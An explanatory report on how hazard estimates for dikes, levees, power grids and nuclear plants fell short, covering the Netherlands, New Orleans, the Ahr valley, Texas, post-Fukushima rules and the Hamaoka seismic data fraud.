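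The committee estimated the yearly chance of the 1953 water level at about 1 in 300, so its standard of 1 in 10,000 was meant to make such a disaster about 30 times rarer. It applied this standard to the coast of central Holland, where some 4 million people lived on low ground. For the south-west, where a flood would do less damage, it accepted about 1 in 4,000, which lowered the design level by 30 centimetres.

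### The cheapest dike height

Van Dantzig approached the problem from the cost side. Suppose that engineers raise a dike by X metres, at a fixed cost I₀ plus k for each metre. Before the work, the sea exceeds the dike with a yearly chance p₀, and each extra metre multiplies that chance by e^(−a). If any exceedance destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, the expected loss each year is p₀Ve^(−aX). At a yearly interest rate r, the present value of all future losses is that amount divided by r. The total cost is

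I₀ + kX + p₀Ve^(−aX)/r

The cheapest height is the one at which another metre of dike costs as much as the losses it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

X = (1/a) ln(a p₀V / rk)

Van Dantzig used deliberately pessimistic inputs for central Holland. The existing dikes could hold back a sea of 4.25 metres, with p₀ = 0.0038 and a = 2.6 per metre. The land and goods (V) were worth 10 billion guilders, and each metre of dike (k) cost 42 million. For r he used 2%, the interest rate minus the growth of national wealth. The ratio of ap₀V (98.8 million) to rk (0.84 million) is then 118, and its natural logarithm is 4.77. Dividing that by a gives an added height X of 1.83 metres, which makes the cheapest total height about 6.1 metres.

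He then allowed for dikes that sink by up to a metre a century and doubled V to cover deaths and disruption, which raised the answer to 6.73 metres. Because every input was pessimistic, he settled on roughly 6 metres as safe enough. The Delta Committee kept 5 metres, arguing that a dike does not necessarily break as soon as the sea passes its design level, whereas the formula assumes total loss.

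At the cost-minimising height, the yearly chance of exceedance is rk/(aV), or 1 in 31,000 with these inputs. This does not depend on p₀, so an economic calculation can suggest a target chance of flooding even when the present chance is unknown. Converting that target into a dike height still requires the sea-level record. If the true p₀ were ten times the estimate, the dike would need to be almost 0.9 metres higher.

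Van Dantzig acknowledged how much his calculation relied on judgement. He wrote that the authorities, rather than scientists, should decide the factor for human lives, and that part of their decision was already hidden in the choice of the other constants. The historians Kruizinga and Lewis argue that the Delta Committee constructed political assumptions and presented them as rational science. Van Dantzig's remarks support their argument on the choice of constants, but the committee stated openly that its frequency was uncertain and that it could not express human sorrow in money.

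The standards later became law, and economists found a fault in the reasoning behind them. Under Van Dantzig's solution, engineers return the dike to the same flood probability each time they raise it. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam) shows that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss, rather than the flood probability, should stay within constant limits. If the property behind a dike grows in value by 2% a year, it is worth 2.7 times as much after 50 years, and a standard of 1 in 10,000 should by then have tightened to about 1 in 27,000. A press release for *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) called the cost-benefit method behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect.

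Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum probability of flooding for each stretch of defence. The standards are meant to keep each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000, and are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. The old standards set a water level that a dike had to withstand, while the new ones also include the chance that a dike fails below that level, as several floodwalls in New Orleans did.

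### New Orleans, 2005

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Levees (earthen embankments) and floodwalls broke in about 50 places, and water covered more than 80% of New Orleans. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* reports 1,118 dead and 135 missing in the area.

The US Army Corps of Engineers based its design on a hypothetical storm called the standard project hurricane. Congress had told the Corps to prepare for the most severe weather "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The Corps took the storm's pressure, size and wind speed from a 1959 Weather Bureau report based on hurricanes from 1900 to 1956.

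Those 57 years were a poor sample. The panel lists 13 major hurricanes that crossed south-east Louisiana or its vicinity between 1851 and 2005. Five came before 1900, only three from 1900 to 1956, and five after 1956. The lower a hurricane's central pressure, the stronger the storm. The most intense of the three had a central pressure of 931 millibars at landfall. Katrina had 920 in 2005, but Camille had already reached the same part of the coast in 1969 with 909.

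In 1979 the government weather agency revised the standard project hurricane to include recent storms. The Corps does not seem to have used the revision, even for a project it later designed on the west bank of the Mississippi. According to The Lens' *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014), legislators amended the law authorising the main project seven times between 1974 and 2000 without changing the standard of protection.

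The defences were also lower than their designers intended. Builders had confused a reference level on land with mean sea level, which left the walls along the drainage canals 0.3 to 0.6 metres too low. At the Industrial Canal, a shipping channel through the east of the city, the walls had sunk with the ground and were more than 0.6 metres below their design height. Katrina's surge there peaked about 0.5 metres above the walls. If the walls had been at their design height, the still water would have stayed just below the top, although waves of more than a metre would have gone over.

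The breaches were of two kinds, and the table shows the main ones from the panel's account. An *I-wall* is a thin wall of concrete and steel sheets set into the top of a levee.

| Breach | Water level when it failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17th Street Canal | About 1.5 m below the top | I-wall and levee slid on soft clay |
| London Avenue Canal, south | About 1.5 m below the top | Water pressure cracked the marsh layer, and the sand beneath washed out |
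| London Avenue Canal, north | Below the top | I-wall and levee slid on loose sand |
| Industrial Canal, east bank, north | Below the top | I-wall and levee slid on marsh soil |
| Industrial Canal, east bank, south, and west bank | Up to 0.5 m above the top | Falling water scoured away the soil supporting the I-walls |
| Most other breaches | Above the top | Overflowing water eroded the levees |

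In the overtopped sections, the load did exceed the design value, and the damage depended on how the Corps had built the levees. Those of compacted clay with good grass cover mostly survived, but many built by pumping in wet sand and silt washed away completely.

The first four I-walls in the table failed at loads they should have withstood. At the 17th Street Canal, the water was well below the design level when the wall failed. The designers had assumed a soil strength of 0.19 tons per square foot, but the clay at the breach averaged about 0.13. They had combined samples from 2.4 kilometres of levee and drilled through its centre, where the embankment's weight had compressed and strengthened the clay. They had also aimed for a *factor of safety*, the resisting force divided by the driving force, of only 1.3, although Corps guidance calls for at least 1.4 to 1.5.

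Rising water then bent the wall away from the canal and opened a gap in front of its base. Water filled the gap, pushed on the buried part of the wall and shortened the surface along which the soil resisted sliding. In the panel's analysis, the gap lowered the factor of safety by about 30%, enough to bring a wall designed for 1.3 down to roughly 1, the point of failure. The Corps had seen a warning of this in 1985, when a test wall moved nearly 8 centimetres at ground level and researchers wrote that failure might have been imminent. In the late 1990s, computer models of the same test showed water entering such a gap, but nobody rechecked the existing walls.

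Investigators agree that breaches caused most of the flooding, but disagree about how much came through the I-walls. The Corps's own inquiry attributed 65% of the flooding to four I-wall breaches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*. The engineers' panel attributes about two-thirds to all breaches combined, which leaves a smaller share for the I-walls. The Lens writes that surge did not overwhelm most of the broken levees, whereas the panel found that overtopping caused most of the breaches. The panel's account is more reliable because it is based on site-by-site evidence. The few I-wall breaches mattered so much because they opened into low, densely populated districts.

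Simulations suggest that nearly two-thirds of the deaths would not have happened if the levees and walls had held and the pumps had worked. Even then, rain and overtopping would have caused the worst property losses in the city's history.

The Corps rebuilt the system to withstand a 100-year storm surge. The walls are much stronger than before, but there is still a 33% chance of a larger surge within 40 years. A National Academies committee warned that levees reduce the risk without removing it. It recommended raising the ground floors of buildings to at least the 100-year flood level where people could not move away, according to Insurance Journal's *Levees Won't Save New Orleans in Extreme Events* (2009).

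### The Ahr valley, 2021

The Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, rose so high on the night of 14 July 2021 that it destroyed two river gauges, and 134 people died in the valley. Researchers estimate from marks left by the water that the flow peaked at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres a second at the village of Altenahr.

Before the July 2021 flood, the official 100-year flow at Altenahr was 241 cubic metres a second, and the highest flow measured at the gauge was 236, in June 2016, according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), in the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler. The state also published a map for an "extreme" flood, using a flow 1.26 times the 100-year value.

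The calculation used the continuous gauge record, which began in the 1940s and so left out the two worst known floods. These killed 64 people in 1804 and 57 in 1910, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*. The regional government planned flood defences in the 1920s but never built them. A house in the village of Dernau still carried the high-water marks of both floods.

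Old flood marks give a height rather than a flow, so they are harder to use than gauge readings. Roggenkamp and Herget (2014), in *Reconstructing Peak Discharges of Historic Floods of the River Ahr, Germany*, worked out the flows by reconstructing the old shape and roughness of the valley floor. Estimates for Altenahr based on their work, available seven years before the 2021 disaster, are about 1,090 cubic metres a second for 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440, and about 500 for 1910.

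After the 2021 flood, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, fitted the generalised extreme value distribution first to the gauge record alone and then to a longer series that included five historical floods. In the longer series, they filled the years without a known large flood with flows drawn at random from the gauge record. They repeated this 10,000 times, varying the flows of the historical floods within their uncertainty. They left the 2021 flood out of both fits, so analysts could have made the same comparison before it happened.

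| | Gauge record, 1946–2019 | With five historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1–0.4) |
| 100-year flow | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flow | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465–795) |
| Return period of a flood of 1,090 m³/s | More than 100 million years | About 8,700 years (2,600–58,700) |

The first fit matched the gauge readings very well, but the longer series raised the estimated 100-year flow by 39% and nearly doubled the 1,000-year estimate. The model had to be wrong, because it gave a return period of 100 million years for an event that had happened in 1804.

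The second fit probably still makes the largest floods look too rare. If a flood of 1,090 cubic metres a second came on average once in 8,700 years, the chance of two or more in 500 years would be about 1 in 600. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most yearly maxima on the Ahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910, 2016 and 2021 came in summer. The many ordinary winter floods dominate the fit, so the curve matches the few extreme summer ones poorly.

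Leaving out old floods was normal practice in Germany. The national guidance on flood maps does not require them, converting old flood marks into flows takes a lot of work, and engineers have altered many rivers since. The climate may also have been different. These are good reasons to give an old flood a wide margin of error, but not to leave it out, because relying on the gauge record alone can cause a much larger error. Three floods of about 500 cubic metres a second or more in 218 years average roughly one every 73 years. At that rate, a 74-year record has a 36% chance of containing none.

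A corrected 100-year flow would not have been enough to warn residents, since even the new 1,000-year flow is little more than half the flow of 2021. Simulating the 1804 flood was more informative. The simulated flood covered nearly the same area as the 2021 flood, including large parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 victims lived. The official map for extreme floods had shown relatively little danger to the town's built-up areas. The 2021 flood spread slightly farther than the simulated one, partly because debris blocked the bridges and raised the water behind them.

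Vorogushyn and colleagues propose basing Germany's extreme-flood maps on roughly the 1,000-year flood and overlaying the outline of the largest well-documented historical flood. They say it is speculation whether better maps would have changed the outcome, which also depended on decisions by local emergency managers. The state provisionally enlarged the valley's legal flood zone in autumn 2021. In a January 2026 release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, geographers at Leipzig University report that sediments in the valley record the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 and a previously unidentified flood. They conclude that such floods are normal in the valley over centuries to millennia.

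### Texas, February 2021

Like the designers of flood defences, power grid operators plan for a worst case. Most of Texas depends on a grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which has only limited connections to its neighbours. In November 2020 ERCOT published its scenarios for the coming winter. It expected demand to peak at 57,699 megawatts. In its most severe scenario, demand reached 67,208 megawatts while breakdowns removed 9,879 megawatts of supply, which left 1,352 megawatts to spare. ERCOT based its expected level of outages on winters since 2017.

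On the morning of 16 February 2021, during a long freeze, demand would have reached about 76,800 megawatts if everyone had had power, only 14% more than in the worst-case scenario. Breakdowns at gas, coal and nuclear plants had removed more than 26,200 megawatts, over two and a half times the outages in that scenario. The grid was short by about 28,300 megawatts. Most of the scenario's error came from underestimating outages.

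*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the federal regulator FERC and the grid-reliability organisation NERC, reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and that at least 210 died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Operators cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand across Texas and neighbouring states, the largest controlled blackout in American history. In Texas this prevented an uncontrolled collapse of the whole grid, which would have been much harder to reverse.

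Planners who looked back further than 2017 would have found worse winters. Freezes had caused blackouts in Texas in December 1989, when Houston was colder than in 2021, and again in February 2011. FERC and NERC count the 2021 freeze as the fourth in ten years to endanger the grid in that part of the country. By one of their measures, unplanned outages were more than four times as large in 2021 as in 2011. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) lists totals of 61,800 megawatts for 2021 and 29,700 for 2011, a ratio of about two. The earlier freezes showed that cold could disable many plants at once, but not how many it would disable in 2021.

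After the 2011 blackouts, investigators had recommended better protection against cold (Utility Dive, 2021), but many owners had not done enough. According to Donelan's summary, *FERC releases final report on Texas power outages (2021)*, 81% of the freeze-related outages at generating units occurred at temperatures warmer than the units' own stated design limits. This may be partly because a limit stated as an air temperature does not account for wind and freezing rain, which also chill and ice up equipment.

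Gas supplies failed as well. American gas production fell by 28% between 4 and 17 February, the largest monthly fall on record. Gas-fired units made up 604 of the 1,045 that broke down, reduced their output or failed to start. The two systems depended on each other, so trouble could pass back and forth between them:

1. Cold froze equipment at gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the supply of fuel.
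2. Power plants that could not get enough gas cut their output or stopped.
3. ERCOT ordered blackouts to keep demand in line with supply.
4. Some of the blackouts cut power to gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply again.

Sixty-seven sites in the fuel supply chain had joined a scheme in which large customers agree to have their power cut in an emergency. Gas companies had also failed to tell electricity companies which of their sites were critical.

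This loop made the crisis worse, but it did not start it or account for most of it. Gas deliveries to some customers, including power plants, were already falling days before the blackouts. Outages that owners attributed to a shortage of fuel peaked at about 6,700 megawatts, while those they attributed directly to the weather peaked at about 30,000. Wind, coal, solar and nuclear plants also failed. The cold raised demand and disabled every type of supply at the same time. ERCOT's most severe scenario combined high demand with high outages, but it allowed for far too few outages.

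A Texas law of June 2021 required power plants and some gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather. BIC Magazine's *FERC NERC recommend winterization improvements* lists recommendations from FERC and NERC, which include building or refitting plants to work at specific temperatures, chosen from data on extreme weather, and allowing for wind and precipitation. NERC's later standard defines each site's temperature as the one below which 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have fallen. That is about four hours in an average winter, and the starting date leaves out the freeze of 1989.

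### Sorting the four cases

| | Short record | Known evidence left out | Changed conditions | Failure below the design value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Two floods above 3 m in a century | 1940s estimate of about 4 m, not applied to most old dikes | Land sinking and sea rising | Not established |
| New Orleans | Hurricanes of 1900–1956 | Later and earlier hurricanes; tests of I-walls | Ground and walls sinking | Four I-walls |
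| Ahr | Gauge readings from 1946 | Floods of 1804 and 1910 | Possible, but not shown | None: the valley relied on maps |
| Texas | Outages in winters since 2017 | Freezes of 1989 and 2011 | Not shown to be decisive | Most freeze-related outages |

Every row has an entry under both short record and omitted evidence, but the importance of each varies from row to row. The Ahr is the clearest case of a record that was too short, and analysts could have lengthened it with little effort by using published numbers. In the Netherlands, the statistics available by the 1940s were enough to show that the dikes were too low. A longer record would have added little, because the obstacle was the cost of raising hundreds of kilometres of dikes.

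The flood defences in New Orleans failed in two ways. Water overtopped some of them, and a better choice of design hurricane and regular corrections for sinking ground would have reduced this. The wall at the 17th Street Canal failed with the water 1.5 metres below its top, so neither measure would have saved it. Raising that wall without checking its foundations could have made the failure worse by allowing deeper water to build up behind it.

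With a more realistic winter scenario, ERCOT would have expected a shortage in Texas, but it could not have built new plants in the few months before the freeze. The shortage would have been much smaller if existing plants had worked down to the temperatures their owners had stated. Checking those claims required inspections and tests, because weather data could not show whether a plant would run in such cold.

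## Safety rules for events beyond the design basis

If a regulator accepts that a design basis may be too low, it can raise it, require margin above it, require emergency equipment that works whatever caused the accident, limit the harm when a defence fails, or make owners reassess the hazard at intervals. Most nuclear regulators now combine these measures in different proportions.

| Measure | What it buys | What it costs |
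|---|---|---|
| Higher design basis | Fewer exceedances | Expensive at an existing plant, and the new value may also be wrong |
| Margin above it | Protection against a moderate error | Little help against a hazard that designers left out |
| Portable equipment | Help in accidents that nobody foresaw | Needs time, trained people and a store that survives |
| Limits on consequences | Fewer deaths when a defence fails | Lost land, disruption and false alarms |
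| Periodic re-assessment | A way for new evidence to change the design | Repeated studies, which the owner may want to come out low |

Suppose again that the frequency of a load falls tenfold when the load doubles. Raising the design load by 50% then makes exceedances 3.8 times rarer. Portable equipment that prevents fuel damage in nine exceedances out of ten makes damage ten times rarer, even if engineers have badly underestimated the hazard. But if half the floods that disable the plant also disable the portable equipment, damage becomes only 1.8 times rarer.

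### Design extension conditions and cliff edges

The IAEA standard *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (2016) requires designers to plan for some accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve more failures. These *design extension conditions* include the loss of all alternating-current power and accidents in which the fuel melts. Designers must show that any release of radioactive material would stay within acceptable limits, but they can use best estimates instead of the cautious assumptions that apply to design-basis accidents, which makes the extra protection cheaper but less certain to work.

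The IAEA asks that safety equipment in general have enough margin against natural hazards to avoid a cliff-edge effect just above the design load. Equipment needed as a last resort to prevent a large or early release must also survive natural events more severe than those in the design basis. The standard gives no figure for either margin, so national regulators have to decide how much is enough.

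Analysts look for cliff edges by raising the load in small steps and listing the equipment that fails at each step. At Fukushima Daiichi, this would have revealed the cliff edge at the main buildings. Sealing a door or moving a switchboard can be much cheaper than building a higher sea wall. But analysts find cliff edges only for the hazards they think to test.

### The European stress tests

The European Union ran such an exercise on its nuclear plants in 2011 and 2012, with Switzerland and Ukraine also taking part. In these *stress tests*, owners considered earthquakes and floods above the design values. They then assumed the loss of power and cooling water, regardless of the cause, and calculated how long each plant could last. National regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries reviewed them.

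In October 2012 the European Commission reported that 54 of the 145 reactors examined did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 did not meet those for floods. At 81 reactors, owners kept emergency equipment in places that might not survive widespread devastation. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost 30 to 200 million euros per reactor. The tests found many weaknesses quickly because nobody had to agree first on how likely each event was. They depended heavily on engineers' judgement of when equipment would fail, and left each country to decide what to fix.

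France required a "hardened core" at each nuclear plant, a small set of equipment that includes an extra diesel generator and water supply. This equipment must withstand an earthquake at least 1.5 times as strong as the plant's design earthquake. Strengthening a few items costs less than strengthening everything, although the owner may still lose the reactor. Since 2014, EU law has also required a safety reassessment of every plant at least every ten years.

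### Portable equipment and the American dispute of 2019

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and its normal means of removing heat, at all its reactors at once. Operators would first rely on batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable generators, pumps and hoses stored on site. More equipment would arrive from two national depots. The industry calls this programme FLEX.

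The NRC also told owners to re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards with updated information, as Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) describes. A general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, was supposed to combine the two efforts. In separate views published by the NRC, one commissioner explained that owners would have had to protect the FLEX equipment against the re-evaluated hazards.

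The final version, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), requires less. Owners must reasonably protect the equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's existing design basis, which at many sites are milder than the re-evaluated hazard. Power Magazine reports that the NRC had ordered 33 plants to study their earthquake risk in detail because the re-evaluated hazard exceeded the design basis. *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that roughly two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design.

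The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. Stephen Burns, who dissented along with Jeff Baran, wrote that the changes would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The majority replied that the commission's 2015 approval of a staff recommendation was not a proper way to impose requirements on plant owners. It instructed NRC staff to decide plant by plant whether a re-evaluated hazard justified changing, suspending or revoking a licence.

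The advantage of the case-by-case approach is that it doesn't require the same work at a site where the new flood level is a few centimetres higher as at one where it is metres higher. But it suits portable equipment poorly, because that equipment is meant for floods above the design basis, and storage that withstands only the design flood may fail when the plant needs the equipment. How much the decision weakened safety depends on where each plant keeps its equipment and what its owner did voluntarily.

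The commissioners also removed requirements for drills and some training, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, although the guidance still recommends drills. Workers have to connect portable equipment by hand, possibly in the dark and among debris, so practice affects whether the equipment works.

More recent American proposals mostly aim to reduce regulatory burdens. In December 2025, in response to an executive order, the NRC proposed that certain regulations expire on set dates unless it renews them (NRC, 2025). One of these regulations requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. That rule explicitly addresses a beyond-design-basis event.

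In 2026 the NRC proposed its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, presented as removing "rigid frameworks". The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the proposal would affect emergency preparedness and the definitions of events that applicants must analyse. According to Power Magazine, it also covers design changes during construction and operation. The proposal responds to President Trump's order for strict limits on when the NRC can demand changes to a reactor under construction. Such limits protect builders from costly delays but make it harder to act on new evidence about a hazard.

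### Japan's standards of 2013

Japan replaced its regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012 and introduced new standards in July 2013. The law now lets the NRA apply new requirements to existing plants, a power its predecessor lacked. Owners must treat a fault as active if they cannot rule out movement in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years, and must look back as far as 400,000 years where the evidence is unclear. They must also use tsunami deposits to check the design tsunami. Sea walls are still the main defence, but plants also need watertight doors, mobile generators and mobile pumps.

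The standards have kept many reactors shut for years. By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In November 2024 the NRA formally rejected an application for the first time. It was for the Tsuruga 2 reactor, whose owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it and had earlier altered its descriptions of rock samples from the site.

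A law that took full effect in June 2025 allows reactors to run beyond 60 years by not counting some of the time they spent shut down. It also requires owners to have a plan for managing ageing approved after 30 years of operation and at least every ten years after that. The plans deal mainly with the plant's condition, so the NRA still has to use its separate powers if new evidence raises the estimated hazard.

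### Walls for the frequent tsunami, evacuation for the rare one

Since 2011, Japanese planners have used two levels of tsunami to protect coastal towns. A *Level 1* tsunami happens about once every several decades to 150 years, and sea walls should stop it. A *Level 2* tsunami is the largest that scientists consider possible, and may come only once in many centuries. Planners do not try to keep a tsunami that large out of towns, so they rely on warnings, evacuation routes, tall buildings where people can shelter, and limits on building in exposed areas.

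This approach avoids the cost of walls high enough to stop a tsunami like the one in 2011, but it means that tsunamis will overtop the walls often by nuclear standards. If water overtops a wall once in 150 years on average, the chance of at least one flood in 50 years is 28%. Many lives then depend on how quickly people leave, and a wall can make them slower to leave. In 2011, some residents of Taro, which had sea walls 10 metres high, reportedly stayed because they trusted the walls.

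Evacuation also involves many false alarms. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025, Japanese authorities told about two million people to leave the coast, but the waves reached only a little over a metre. Frequent false alarms may make people less likely to respond.

A nuclear plant cannot use the same compromise, because operators have to keep cooling the fuel after everyone else has left. Its design must also cover the rare event. At the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, the owner based its design earthquakes partly on the government's model of the largest possible earthquake in the Nankai Trough.

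### Hamaoka: the 2009 earthquake and the new design values

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka reactors stand above the expected source of that earthquake. On 11 August 2009, a much smaller earthquake, of magnitude 6.5, shook the ground at reactor 5 nearly three times as strongly as at reactors 1 to 4 (Kamisawa, 2026, *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*). The shaking partly exceeded reactor 5's design limits, and investigators found that soft ground beneath it had amplified the waves. Reactor 5 restarted in February 2011, but in May the prime minister asked Chubu Electric to shut down the whole plant.

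The company later applied to restart reactors 3 and 4 under the new standards. It also built a 22-metre sea wall. In Chubu Electric's slides of January 2024, the design earthquake has a peak acceleration of 1,200 gal around reactors 1 to 4 and, to allow for the amplification, 2,094 gal around reactor 5. One gal is a centimetre per second squared, so these values are about 1.2 and 2.1 times gravity. An earlier safety check had used 800 gal.

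To calculate the shaking from a large fault, Chubu Electric added up many small simulated earthquakes spread across its surface. Random numbers determined details of the rupture, so each run produced a different ground motion, or "wave". The company told the NRA that it used the following steps for each assumed earthquake:

1. Simulate 20 waves.
2. Calculate the *response spectrum* of each, which shows how strongly structures with different natural periods of vibration would respond.
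3. Average the 20 spectra.
4. Choose the wave closest to the average as the representative one.

Even if the company had done this honestly, many of the simulated waves would have been stronger than the representative one. The Japanese tsunami method, by contrast, uses the highest water level from all its runs. At Hamaoka, much of the caution had to come from assuming severe earthquakes, and the company calculated 225 cases.

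### How Chubu Electric chose the waves

In its March 2026 report to the government, Chubu Electric admitted that its staff had used two other procedures. In one, which was in use by about 2012, they generated many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 for one case, and chose which set to use. The representative wave was the one closest to the average of its set, but the regulator did not know that the staff had generated other sets.

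From 2018, staff sometimes chose the wave before they assembled the set. In May that year, the NRA had told Chubu Electric to analyse the A-17 fault near the plant and to assume that earthquakes could begin at a shallower depth than 8 kilometres. The company changed the depth to 5 kilometres, which was more severe, and had to repeat its calculations. If none of the sets had a suitable representative, staff put all the waves (2,000, if there were 100 sets) into a spreadsheet and picked out those within the design spectrum. They chose one of these, then selected 19 others that would make it look closest to the average.

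For earthquakes that combined several faults, the staff searched for waves within a limit such as 1.1 times the design spectrum, without first looking for a suitable set. They then asked the engineers responsible for the plant's earthquake resistance to check their choice. The design value therefore helped determine the hazard estimate it should have been based on.

A simplified example shows how large an underestimate this kind of selection can produce. Suppose each wave's strength is a single number, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.3. The average of 20 waves chosen at random will usually be within about 7% of the true typical value. The weakest of 100 such sets will have an average about 15% too low, and the 20 weakest of 2,000 waves will have an average about 55% too low. Real waves leave less freedom to select, because they have to fit in three directions and at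 many periods. Chubu Electric's staff were also looking for waves that fitted the design spectrum, which need not be the weakest. In March 2026 the company said it had not established how its choices affected the results, so the size of the underestimate was still unknown.

Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) reports, citing a single unnamed source, that Chubu Electric began selecting favourable waves after the 2009 earthquake to avoid an order to strengthen reactor 5. The company left the question to the outside investigators, who concluded that the manipulation had begun by around 2012. That finding neither confirms nor rules out the earlier date.

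### Discovery and the regulator's response

Staff in Chubu Electric's nuclear civil engineering department objected repeatedly from August 2018, but the company did not correct its documents. World Nuclear News reports that senior managers also dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. In 2023 the NRA judged the design earthquake "generally appropriate", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*.

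The NRA learned of the fraud only from an outside tip in February 2025. It began questioning the company in May and asked in October for the contractor's original reports, which contained signs of the selection. Chubu Electric admitted the fraud to the regulator in December and to the public on 5 January 2026. Nuclear Engineering International later reported, citing the NRA's inspection, that the contractor had picked waves from more than 1,000 candidates and in some cases from nearly 30,000. After the questioning began, the company had also rewritten data in 69 of the 225 cases.

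In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Too few documents survived to judge the other 17. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, but top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the long review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The president and the chairman both resigned. Chubu Electric withdrew the restart applications but plans to apply again, and in October it announced a special loss of about 380 billion yen, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*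 (2026).

The NRA had halted its review in January and inspected Chubu Electric. On 1 December Xinhua relayed Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case in the most severe of four categories, with a penalty expected by the end of the year. The industry ministry separately ordered the company to reform. The company responded on 26 November with 36 measures, which an outside committee will monitor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026). It also took action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

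The regulator has been more reluctant to change its own methods. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told parliament on 24 November that the NRA was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable, but would not run its own calculations to check theirs. Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, reports that a party member challenged this by citing the outside committee, which had found that Chubu Electric feared such checks most and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if the NRA had carried them out.

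Traceable data would help only if the requirement covered discarded runs, because the contractor's reports left out the waves that nobody selected. If the NRA reran a case independently but used the company's random numbers, it would get the same favourable set. It would have to use fresh numbers, or fix the company's numbers before the company began. Fixing them in advance and rerunning a small sample would take fairly little work, and would have made both of Chubu Electric's procedures very hard to hide.

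### Why a higher standard rewards a low estimate

A stricter rule improves safety when owners follow it, but it can also give them a reason to underreport the design earthquake. Suppose a plant can withstand 1,200 gal. If the honest estimate of the design earthquake is 1,000 gal, the owner saves nothing by reporting 900. If a stricter rule raises the honest estimate to 1,400 gal, reporting 1,200 saves the owner all the money and time that strengthening the plant would take.

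Hamaoka fits this pattern, since staff began choosing waves in advance after the NRA demanded more severe assumptions. Kamisawa guesses that they wanted to keep the results from going far above 1,200 gal. Chubu Electric's description of how it screened the waves supports that guess.

The 2013 standards also removed the reward for delaying a hazard estimate. In 2008, TEPCO kept its reactors running while it waited for experts to review the tsunami evidence. Under the new rules, a reactor stays shut until the NRA accepts the owner's estimate, so the owner loses money while experts debate it. This also gives the owner more to gain from a quick, low estimate.

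Penalties alone may not deter a company that thinks it will escape notice. With a 10% chance of discovery and a loss of 380 billion yen, the expected cost of cheating is 38 billion yen, so cheating is profitable if it saves more than that. With an 80% chance, the expected cost is 304 billion yen. The calculation is crude because it treats the company as one decision-maker. The people choosing the waves faced reprimands for delay, while most of the loss would fall on shareholders years later. Early checks are therefore more useful than a larger fine at the end.

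A lower standard would also reduce the temptation, but it would allow weaker plants. Strict re-assessment is still justified after Hamaoka, provided that someone other than the owner checks the calculation.

### Do the rules prepare for the last disaster?

Critics of safety regulation often argue that each new rule prepares for the accident that has just happened. After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear plants had to prepare for large fires and explosions. After the flood at Le Blayais, France recalculated the floods its plants might face, and after the 2011 tsunami, Japanese plant owners built sea walls. Each response was sensible, but the next accident may have a different cause, and money spent on one hazard is not available for others.

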